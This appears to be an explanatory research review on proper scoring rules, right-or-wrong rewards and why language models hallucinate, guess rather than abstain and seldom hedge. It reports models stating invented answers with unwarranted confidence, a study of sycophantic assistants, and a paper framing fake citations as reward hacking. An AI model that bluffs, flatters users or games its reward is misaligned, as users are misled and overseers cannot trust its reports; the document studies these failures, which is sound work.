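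Adding more thresholds closes such gaps. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of threshold scores, plus a term that depends only on the outcome. In the version that Gneiting and Raftery prove, the rule is strictly proper exactly when every interval of thresholds, however narrow, has some weight. Each threshold stands for a user with a particular trade-off between two kinds of mistake, and its weight is how much that user's decisions count.

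Equal weights give the Brier score. Adding up the threshold scores from 0 to q gives

∫₀^q (a − t) dt = aq − q²/2.

Since a is 0 or 1, a² equals a, and doubling the result gives 2aq − q² = a − (q − a)². *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* shows that this is the RLCR reward. The logarithmic score instead weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)). A threshold of 0.01 has a weight of about 101, compared with 4 for 0.5, so the logarithmic score penalizes false claims of near-certainty much more heavily than the RLCR reward does.

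At t = 0 the threshold score is a, the right-or-wrong reward, so in the mixture this reward puts all its weight on the threshold 0. No stated confidence can be below 0, so no false report can fall on the wrong side of the threshold, and all three reports earn 0.30 in that column. Gneiting and Raftery's theorem uses only thresholds strictly between 0 and 1. In their version the right-or-wrong reward has no weight at any threshold and consists entirely of the term that depends on the outcome.

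A result associated with Leonard Savage's 1971 work shows the same thing geometrically. For each report q, the expected reward plotted against the true probability p is a straight line, because it equals p times the reward for a correct answer plus 1 − p times the reward for a wrong one. Let G(p) be the expected reward of an honest report. A rule is proper exactly when G is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, and the line for each report q touches G at p = q and never rises above it.

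For the RLCR reward, G(p) = p², and the line for a report of 90% touches this curve at p = 0.9. At p = 0.3, the line is at −0.27 and the curve is at 0.09, so reporting 90% when the true probability is 30% lowers the expected reward by 0.36. For a single threshold score, G is flat up to t and then rises in a straight line, so its only bend is at t. For the right-or-wrong reward, G(p) = p, which is the threshold shape with the bend at p = 0, the edge of the range. Because G is a straight line, every report has that same line, and a false report loses no expected reward.

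Tan and colleagues construct a family of strictly proper rewards, called Overconfidence-k, that converges to the right-or-wrong reward as k grows without limit. Their formulas imply that the weight on a threshold t is proportional to 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1, about 14% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.1, compared with 10% for the Brier score. With k = 1000, the share is 67%. In the limit, all the weight moves to the threshold 0.

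The table shows how the miscalibration penalty changes along the way for an answer with p = 0.5.

| Reward | Penalty for stating 70% | Penalty for stating 30% |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Right-or-wrong | 0 | 0 |

When most of the weight is near 0, the penalty for overstating confidence is smaller than the penalty for understating it. Both penalties shrink as k grows, and at the limit they are equal. Tan and colleagues place the right-or-wrong reward at the overconfident end of their range because the rewards leading up to it penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence, even though the right-or-wrong reward itself has no bias.

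### The probabilities behind a sampled answer

During reinforcement learning, the model samples its answers. Suppose it faces many questions that it can't tell apart, and that the correct answer is A in 50% of them, B in 30% and C in 20%. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and p(y) the probability that y is correct. The expected reward is

Σ π(y)p(y), summing over all answers y.

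If the model gives each answer with the probability that it is correct, its expected reward is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If it always answers A, its expected reward is 0.5. Each unit of probability moved from C to A adds 0.3, however much A already has, so the best strategy is to put all the probability on A.

Statisticians know this as the linear score, which equals the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Gneiting and Raftery (*Journal of the American Statistical Association*, 2007) write that it isn't proper "despite its intuitive appeal", because it encourages forecasters to exaggerate the outcomes they think likeliest. They show this with a bell curve. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree. A forecaster who reports that curve has an average linear score of about 0.28. One who spreads all the probability evenly over the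 half-degree on either side of the centre averages about 0.38, even though the temperature falls outside that range 62% of the time.

The result is different if the model always gives its most probable answer. The score then depends only on which answer has the highest probability under π. Gneiting and Raftery call this the zero-one score and list it as proper but not strictly proper. The table compares the two scores for the same beliefs of 50%, 30% and 20%.

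| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Answer sampled (linear score) | Top answer given (zero-one score) |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% (honest) | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.475 | 0.50 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Under the zero-one score, honest probabilities do as well as any others, but so do exaggerated ones, as long as the answer the model considers most likely still has the highest probability. Right-or-wrong marking can therefore be improper in training, where the model samples its answer, but proper on a benchmark that takes the most probable answer. Benchmarks often approximate that answer with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. After a long chain of reasoning, greedy decoding may not produce the answer the model would sample most often.

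The linear score makes clear how the reward inflates confidence. Someone might ask a model the same question ten times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign of certainty. But if answer A is right half the time, a model that has learned to always say A will agree with itself completely and still be wrong half the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with abdominal pain and fever whose doctor suspects either appendicitis or a kidney stone. Standard training favours giving the likelier diagnosis every time, so sampling again would not reveal the other one.

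Training doesn't necessarily make the model collapse to a single answer. Puri and colleagues trained a model with the right-or-wrong reward on DDXPlus, a medical dataset, and sampled three diagnoses per patient. The three samples contained about 1.9 distinct diagnoses on average, whereas a fully collapsed model would have given only one.

When several answers are certain to be accepted, they all earn the same reward. If the task is to name a prime number below 10, then 2, 3, 5 and 7 each earn 1 point, and every way of dividing the probability among them is optimal. Dymetman (2026) observes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a right-or-wrong reward therefore has infinitely many optimal distributions. A very small KL penalty selects the one that keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the correct answers.

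The penalty also limits exaggeration when the model is uncertain. If p(y) is the average reward, the earlier formula makes the best distribution proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(p(y)/β). Suppose the reference model samples honestly.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 61.7% | 24.8% | 13.5% |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 90.8% | 7.4% | 1.8% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |

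Even the stronger penalty leaves A with more probability than it deserves. Damani and colleagues trained without a KL penalty.

The distortion matters most when π is itself the reported confidence. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe systems that choose from a list of options, such as which office should handle a court document, and output a probability for each. They expect a reward of 1 or 0 to make such a model overconfident, because it optimises accuracy "rather than a proper scoring rule". They also discuss subtracting from the reward the probability that the model gave to the option it sampled, a correction that *SanSi* (2026) uses for a similar model.

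With honest probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the average reward for each option is then 0, so training doesn't favour any of them. If the model drifts to 70%, 20% and 10%, the average rewards become −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1, which pushes it back towards the honest probabilities. On average, the updates follow half the gradient of the Brier score.

A chatbot's stated confidence can differ from its sampling probabilities. It can answer A every time and add that it is 50% sure, which is honest and still earns the highest possible reward. So the incentive to concentrate on one answer doesn't imply an incentive to overstate confidence in words.

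### How papers word the claim

The claim that the reward favors guessing depends only on the choice between answering and abstaining, and most recent papers state it accurately. Puri and colleagues write that models are "incentivized to guess when uncertain". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) states that guessing beats declining whenever the answer has any chance of being correct. Moon writes that a guess "never scores worse than an abstention", which also holds at p = 0, where the two score the same.

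Damani and colleagues write that the right-or-wrong reward "incentivizes overconfident guessing" because it rewards a lucky guess as much as a confident correct answer and treats an abstention like an error. Treating abstentions like errors does create an incentive to guess. But rewarding lucky guesses and confident correct answers equally gives the model no incentive to sound more or less confident. "Overconfident" is fair if it means answering without enough evidence, or giving one answer more often than the evidence supports. It doesn't fairly describe the numerical confidence a model states unless the checker marks down hedged answers.

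*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from the incentive to guess that models "learn to maximize perceived confidence and fluency", which it says correlate with reward. This conclusion holds only if the grader responds to tone, as a human rater or a language model judge might. A program that compares a date with an answer key gives the same point for "30 September" however the model phrases the rest of the reply.

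*SanSi* says that a reward of 1 or 0 "trains the answer, not the probability". The gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy can therefore change while the confidence stays the same. Suppose a model says 90% about everything, and training raises its accuracy on the practised type of question from 40% to 60%. Its overconfidence on those questions falls from 50 points to 30. On an unfamiliar type of question, where it is right 20% of the time, its stated confidence is still 70 points too high.

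## The use of the argument to explain hallucination

Language models state falsehoods before anyone grades their answers, so right-or-wrong scoring can't fully explain hallucination. Kalai and colleagues therefore explain it in two parts. First, pretraining produces a model that states falsehoods, even if everything in its training text was true. Second, later training could remove these falsehoods, but many survive because developers select models by benchmark scores that favour guessing. The argument about expected scores supports the second part, which explains why hallucination persists.

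### How true text can produce false statements

Kalai and colleagues assume ideal training text, in which every statement is true and some are admissions of ignorance. A model trained on this text could avoid falsehoods by always outputting "I don't know" or by only repeating passages from the text. But pretraining aims to match the distribution of the text, and neither kind of model would do so.

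The proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text, and half are random picks from all the plausible falsehoods. A language model can take this test without extra training. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and as an error otherwise. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is

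err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model's own output is false, and err_iiv is the share of the test that the model gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It covers all the statements that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and equals the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the source.

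The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. A falsehood misclassified as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. True statements misclassified as errors have twice the share of the source that they have of the test, and the model gives statements below the cut-off the same total probability as the source does, to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can go to true statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

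A woman's birthday may be missing from the training text even though the source always gives the true date. A question about her birthday then has 364 false answers and two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know".

| What the model does | Share of test wrong | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
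| Always gives the true date | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |
| Always abstains | 50% | 1 | none | 0% |

A model that treats all dates alike gives each a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the true date is classified as an error like the others. A model that always abstains gets the same half of the test wrong, but its δ is 1 because it puts all its probability on a response that the source never gives. The bound therefore allows it an error rate of zero.

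Pretraining tends to reduce a large δ. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the real text. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of this loss when the probabilities of all the statements above the cut-off are scaled up or down together. If δ isn't zero, some rescaling lowers the loss, and an optimiser that can do that rescaling will do it. The model that always abstains could lower its loss by moving probability from "I don't know" to the dates.

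This loss is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so pretraining does not reward a model for overstating its confidence. If the model has no information about which of 365 dates is correct, equal probabilities represent that ignorance accurately. The falsehood appears when the system samples one of those dates and states it. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* attributes hallucination to training in which correct guesses are rewarded and incorrect ones are not penalized. That description fits the right-or-wrong reward but not pretraining, where any probability on the wrong word raises the loss.

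### The singleton rate

How often a pretrained model must err depends on how many facts are missing from its training text. One can estimate this from the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the text. The approach builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how likely the next observation is to be something new.

Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two strangers once each. Two of the ten mentions are of people whose birthdays appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. If we set aside one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the other nine is about the same person. So the next birthday from the same source has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to someone new.

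In an example from Kalai and colleagues, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, so a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Their proof describes a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen, including those that appeared only once, and errs only on those it hasn't seen. Its error rate is still close to the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once.

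No training method can do much better while staying calibrated, because the theorem treats birthdays as random. Kalai and colleagues point out in the proof that one can imagine drawing the true birthdays of unseen people after training, so nothing the model learned can help it tell those dates from false ones.

The exact theorem subtracts some terms from the singleton rate, sr. With N training examples, there is at least a 99% probability that

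err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). With a million examples and δ = 0, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only 7.7%. With a billion examples, it guarantees 18.9%. "At least 20%" is therefore a rounded version for very large training sets.

Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the training text answers half of the questions about obscure people with "I don't know". A calibrated model then abstains on about half of the questions about people it has never seen and invents answers to the rest. This is because it has learned how often the writers abstained, which doesn't depend on what the model has read.

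The singleton rate is only a lower bound on the error rate, which can be much higher. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet invented references are a well-known kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may store such details poorly. They also attribute miscounted letters to a fault in the model. The OpenAI preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered two or three. The word has one D, but the model receives it as four chunks, D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

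Kalai and colleagues cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination for facts that satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The bound applies to calibrated models, and later training can make a model less calibrated in the sense of δ. The OpenAI preprint therefore concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. It gives the example of a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, said in a talk on the work that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

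*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that hallucination is inevitable, but its proofs show only that no model can answer everything correctly, not that a model must state falsehoods when it can abstain. One proof lists all computable models and all inputs, and defines a "truth" that differs from the first model's output on the first input, the second model's output on the second input, and so on, so that every model is wrong somewhere. This proof counts any output that differs from the truth as a hallucination, including "I don't know." Another proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, and allows the model to answer only yes or no, so the model can't abstain.

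*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal of the OpenAI preprint, attributes hallucination to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It argues that incentives affect only how hallucination appears on the surface, and that removing it requires an additional component outside the model. The pretraining half of the preprint's account also holds that falsehoods arise without any incentive to guess, although its proof doesn't depend on the transformer. The two papers disagree about what incentives can change. GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 20.8% to 76.7% when the prompt told it to guess. The same network produced both figures, so its architecture alone doesn't determine the rate of false answers. However, this result doesn't show that the rate could fall to zero while the model remained useful.

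### The benchmark review

If later training could remove hallucinations, something else has to explain why they persist. Kalai and colleagues point to the scores developers use to judge their models. They examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards as of June 2025.

| How the benchmark grades answers | Benchmarks | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
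| Multiple choice or a match with a reference answer | BIG-Bench Hard, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Equivalence to a reference answer | Omni-MATH, the hardest level of MATH | None |
| Programs that check whether the response followed instructions | IFEval | None |
| Software tests | SWE-bench | None |
| A language model's rating on a ten-point scale | WildBench | Partial |

Nine of the ten tests use binary grading, but not all of them encourage a model to invent facts. IFEval's tasks include writing a summary of more than 300 words without commas, so a model's ignorance rarely matters. On a test like GPQA, which has difficult science questions with a few options each, a blind guess has a good chance of earning a point.

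The leaderboards also don't cover everything developers measure. HELM, the project behind one of them, contains hundreds of evaluations, and some accept "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluations that accept it get less attention. They note that Google and OpenAI have both published results on several of the ten evaluations, including GPQA and SWE-bench.

One good hallucination benchmark wouldn't be enough, because a model that stops guessing loses points on every benchmark where some of its guesses were right. The OpenAI preprint contrasts hallucination with a model's habit of starting replies with "Certainly", which one test can correct because dropping the word hardly affects other scores. In an experiment with four frontier models, Kalai and colleagues found that a simple consistency check reduced wrong answers but also lowered each model's accuracy on SimpleQA by between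 3 and 13 points.

SimpleQA records abstentions separately, but Kalai and colleagues note that developers often report only accuracy, which isn't what its creators intended. On the plain questions, o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, although it made about 12 additional errors for each additional correct answer. Deducting a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead, with 13.9 points per hundred questions to o4-mini's 12.9.

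### From benchmark scores to model behaviour

The least certain step in the account is the claim that benchmarks influence models. A leaderboard doesn't directly change a model's weights, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. Measuring it would require something like a developer's records of rejected candidate models, with their scores and abstention rates.

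*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to answer as causes of hallucination, but don't separate the two empirically. It proposes to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model's ability is about the same in both cases, and only the honest response differs.

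One could also argue, without relying on leaderboards, that models guess because developers train them directly on right-or-wrong rewards. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, takes this view in the company's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, where he describes reinforcement learning as rewarding guesses and penalising abstentions. This explanation has fewer causal steps than the one based on leaderboards, but it is a separate claim that a review of benchmarks can't test. Testing it would require training runs that differ only in their reward.

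GPT-5-mini fits the account poorly. It abstains on most SimpleQA questions and has lower accuracy than its predecessor, but binary benchmarks didn't stop OpenAI from releasing it. Developers also state aims other than high scores on such benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's published guidelines, which rank abstaining below a correct answer but above a wrong one, and a recent Anthropic report that uses a "net score", which deducts one point per error.

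They acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, but claim that accuracy scores make further reductions harder. This claim is compatible with the example of GPT-5-mini, but it is much harder to test because it concerns how far hallucination would have fallen if developers had used other scores.

HalluHard, a benchmark of conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, provides some circumstantial evidence. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the open models Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7-Thinking did especially badly on it, although they usually compete with top models elsewhere. The article also reports a suspicion that their developers optimised them for benchmark scores. That would fit the argument, but the models could also hallucinate more for other reasons, such as knowing fewer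 facts.

### Whether a model can tell what it doesn't know

Changing the incentive helps only if the model has some signal that distinguishes likely errors from likely correct answers. Without one, it would have to abstain at random, and the same fraction of its remaining answers would be wrong as before.

There is good evidence that models have some signal of this kind. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews explanations of hallucination and cites a 2022 study in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. The OpenAI preprint adds that a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, carry information about whether a statement is true.

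GPT-5-mini also seems to abstain more often on questions it would get wrong. When it could abstain on SimpleQA questions, 43% of its answers were right. When it was prompted to guess instead, only about 9% of the additional answers were right. If it had been abstaining at random, the two rates should have been about the same.

But the signal is far from perfect. When GPT-5-mini answered rather than abstaining, it was wrong more than half the time. DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays for Kalai even though the prompt asked it to respond only if it knew. When Kalai and colleagues told four frontier models that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. The models may be able to identify many hopeless questions but not to judge whether an answer is at least 75% or 90% likely to be right.

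Research by Anthropic suggests one way the signal can fail. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) reports that researchers found a circuit in one of the company's models that produces "I don't know" by default. A second signal, for familiar names, switches the circuit off. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question, this second signal can still fire, and the model makes something up. A different scoring rule wouldn't correct this mistake by itself, although training with one might make the second signal more selective.

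### Wrong answers despite the relevant knowledge

A model can also give the wrong answer when it has the facts it needs. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) attribute such errors to strong associations from pretraining that override the details of a question. To test this, they wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to pick the right person. They also asked about the relevant facts separately, with web search turned off.

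Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models saw only the two names as options. Models made many of these errors even when they had answered the separate factual questions correctly. Hu and colleagues found similar mistakes across 500 everyday scenarios in which one option was tempting but physically or practically impossible. Gemini made 18 mistakes, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182.

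The incentive to guess doesn't explain these errors, because the models had to choose one of two options and couldn't abstain. Even if they could abstain, a penalty for errors wouldn't make a model do so when it is wrongly confident in its choice.

The theory behind the experiment is less convincing than the experiment. Hu and colleagues assume that once a prompt has named two candidates, the rest of its content doesn't change their relative weight. If one association appeared nine times as often as the other in pretraining, the model would favour it by nine to one, whichever one the decisive fact supported. This assumption builds in much of the failure the theory is meant to explain. The separate factual questions are better evidence because they test directly whether the knowledge was available.

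Human raters are another possible cause of hallucination. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which response is better. Müller and colleagues cite evidence that raters prefer responses that agree with them. They also cite a 2024 study that found five deployed assistants to be sycophantic, meaning the assistants told users what they wanted to hear. A rater who can't check a date might also prefer a specific answer to an abstention. Training on that preference would reward guessing even without a right-or-wrong score.

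Training on human preferences can also reduce hallucination. The OpenAI preprint cites several studies in which it made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The net effect probably depends on whether raters can recognise the falsehoods.

Models with web search still make claims that their cited sources don't support. The Decoder reports that on HalluHard's research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 cited a wrong or nonexistent source 38.6% of the time without search and 7% with it. Even with search, 29.5% of its claims had content that the source didn't support. A model that has found a relevant paper has less need to guess, so misreading may explain more of these errors than the reward for answering does.

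### Answers without hedges

Even if the account explains why models answer rather than abstain, it doesn't explain why they so seldom express doubt. A program that checks only the final answer gives "probably 30 September" the same point as "30 September", so the right-or-wrong reward encourages models to answer but doesn't encourage them to leave out the hedge. The OpenAI preprint focuses on the decision about what to say and leaves hedging to further work.

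In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked to. They gave 142 factual questions to five open-weight models: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next, gpt-oss-120b and one model each from the Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 families. Each question had a complete version and a version that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". Both versions had the same answer key, so the complete version served as a control for the incomplete one. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring the responses.

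Two raters sorted each answer's wording into three levels. "Hedged" covered phrases such as "I think" and "might", and "assertive" covered words such as "definitely". The middle level, "qualified", covered plain statements and weaker hedges such as "likely".

Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. Most of these were at the middle level, and only 2.1% of all wrong answers were assertive. Since the middle level includes words like "likely", the share of wrong answers with no sign of doubt must be somewhat lower than 75.3%. The prompt also included the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

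The hedges that did appear were only slightly informative. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The three levels separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

The incomplete questions show how the models handled missing information.

| | Complete question | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59.9% | 31.8% |
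| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |

The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions. When they answered, 52.0% of the answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. But they hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The models mentioned the missing information or said whom they had assumed the question was about in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

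Sadi and colleagues see the models' attempts to answer incomplete questions as the pattern that accuracy-only evaluation should produce, and the results fit that explanation. The answers were right 48% of the time, so they earned 0.48 points on average under right-or-wrong scoring, while asking for clarification would have earned nothing. With a deduction of one point per error, the same answers would have lost 0.04 points on average. But the study didn't vary how developers had trained or selected the models, and its conclusions are limited to how the models behaved.

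The study also shows how easily a grader can treat a sensible response as an error. Both raters initially marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, contrary to the scoring instructions. They agreed closely because both made the same mistake. A later check changed 247 labels to abstentions.

Models' failure to hedge their guesses needs a different explanation from the guessing itself. Graders that treat hedged answers as abstentions would discourage hedging, and so would raters who prefer a confident tone. Pretraining may also contribute. Obituary writers state dates of birth without hedging because they know them, and a model that has learned to imitate obituaries will state an invented date in the same way.

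## What training on right-or-wrong rewards does to abstention and calibration

If the expected-score argument describes real training, training a model with the binary correctness reward should make it abstain less often. The model should also give more wrong answers to questions where its success probability p is low, because it now guesses where it used to abstain. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so training on it shouldn't systematically raise or lower it.

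These predictions are hard to test because training also makes the model better at the task. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 20. Training then corrects 20 of the wrong answers and replaces every abstention with a guess, of which 2 are right. The model now has 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones. It makes two fewer errors, but 18 of its 28 errors are on questions where it used to abstain. A good test therefore counts errors on hard questions separately and starts with a model that abstains.

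Rising accuracy also makes changes in calibration harder to interpret. If an overconfident model keeps stating the same confidence while its accuracy rises, the gap between the two shrinks, even though the model has learned nothing about its own reliability. On tasks where accuracy doesn't change, the gap shouldn't either. If it widens on those tasks, confidence must have risen, which the reward gives no reason to expect.

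### Refusals of unanswerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect on abstention most directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using the right-or-wrong reward and Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but every problem in the standard runs had an answer, so abstaining was never rewarded.

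Shi and colleagues then counted refusals on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 mathematical word problems, 1,032 factual questions (such as where all aliens are located), and 246 altered competition problems. A language model had altered the competition problems, for example by deleting a necessary quantity, and people had checked them. After standard training, the models refused very few of the questions in the three sets.

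| Model after training | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the word problems. Shi and colleagues report that refusal rates fell for every model on every set, in some cases by more than 80%. But there was little refusal for training to remove, since the models initially refused only 0 to 20% of the questions, averaged over the three sets.

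Any answer to an unanswerable question is wrong, so the drop from 30% to 8% means 22 more wrong answers per 100 word problems. Training hadn't included such questions, and no answer to one could have earned a point. Training on solvable problems must therefore have changed the models' responses to unsolvable ones. This effect is consistent with the gradient argument but doesn't necessarily follow from it.

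The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the data. A model trained to imitate correct solutions to the same 40,000 problems might also have stopped saying "I don't know", because none of those solutions would have contained the phrase. Shi and colleagues didn't train such a model for comparison, and they didn't hold the length of the reasoning constant. They also counted a refusal only if the model put the exact phrase in its answer box, so "not enough information" counted as an answer.

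Abstention also depends heavily on the training data. In other runs from the same study, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which "I don't know" earned the point. Qwen2.5-7B then refused 81% of the word problems instead of 1%. It also refused 94% of the factual questions, although it had trained only on mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter model refused only 4% of the word problems with this mixture, and it refused most unanswerable questions only when the share was raised to 30%. It may have said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce that response.

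These runs are consistent with the argument, because "I don't know" had become the correct answer to a tenth of the questions. It still earned 0 on a solvable problem, however hard the problem was. The high refusal rates therefore show that the models had learned to detect missing information. None of the three test sets contains questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, such as a stranger's birthday, so the results don't show whether the models would decline those too.

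### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Much of the evidence cited about abstention compares finished models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack necessary context. The researchers made mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its verdicts matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

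Two of the models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, are reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They often invented the missing context, and sometimes gave a definite answer even though their reasoning expressed doubt.

The 24% figure doesn't measure the effect of a reward, although Damani and colleagues cite this study to support the claim that rewarding only correctness increases hallucination. The developers of both models used supervised training on reasoning written by other models and did no reinforcement learning of their own. DeepSeek R1, which the Llama model was trained to imitate, did go through reinforcement learning, so the Llama model could have learned from it to answer rather than abstain. It could also have learned this from the choice of examples, nearly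 all of which would have ended in an answer.

The same study includes a more relevant comparison, using Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the last stage, RLVR, made abstention worse. Differences between model families can't explain this result, because the comparison is between copies of the same model. But the RLVR stage introduced the reward and its training questions together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Post-training as a whole made Tülu abstain more often than its base model on most kinds of unanswerable question, though not on those with missing context.

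Letting the reasoning models write more before answering raised their accuracy on reasoning tasks and generally lowered their abstention. The weights were the same in both conditions, so further training can't explain the difference. If a reasoning model abstains less than an ordinary one, some of the gap may therefore come from how long it reasons.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with up to 32 billion parameters. It compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, using questions from *AbstentionBench* and school mathematics problems with one necessary quantity removed. The prompt told the models that information might be missing and that they should abstain if it was.

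The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the answerable ones correctly, although this result came from four of the six model pairs. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering. The difference between the two groups was 1.67 in log-odds, with a 95% credible interval of 1.54 to 1.80. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute it to reasoning fine-tuning, which covers the examples, the reward and the longer reasoning. One of the six reasoning models is a smaller DeepSeek distillation that learned by imitation.

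Tsvilodub and colleagues found that on unanswerable questions, the models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information. They then kept reasoning and often answered anyway, so at least some of the wrong answers came after the model had identified what was missing. A reward that gives no credit for stopping would encourage this, but so would training models to imitate long solutions that always end in an answer. The researchers also designed a reward that discourages further reasoning once the missing information has been identified, which raised abstention performance by 14.7% on average. About 60% of the questions in their training mixture were unanswerable, which could also have increased abstention, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from shorter reasoning.

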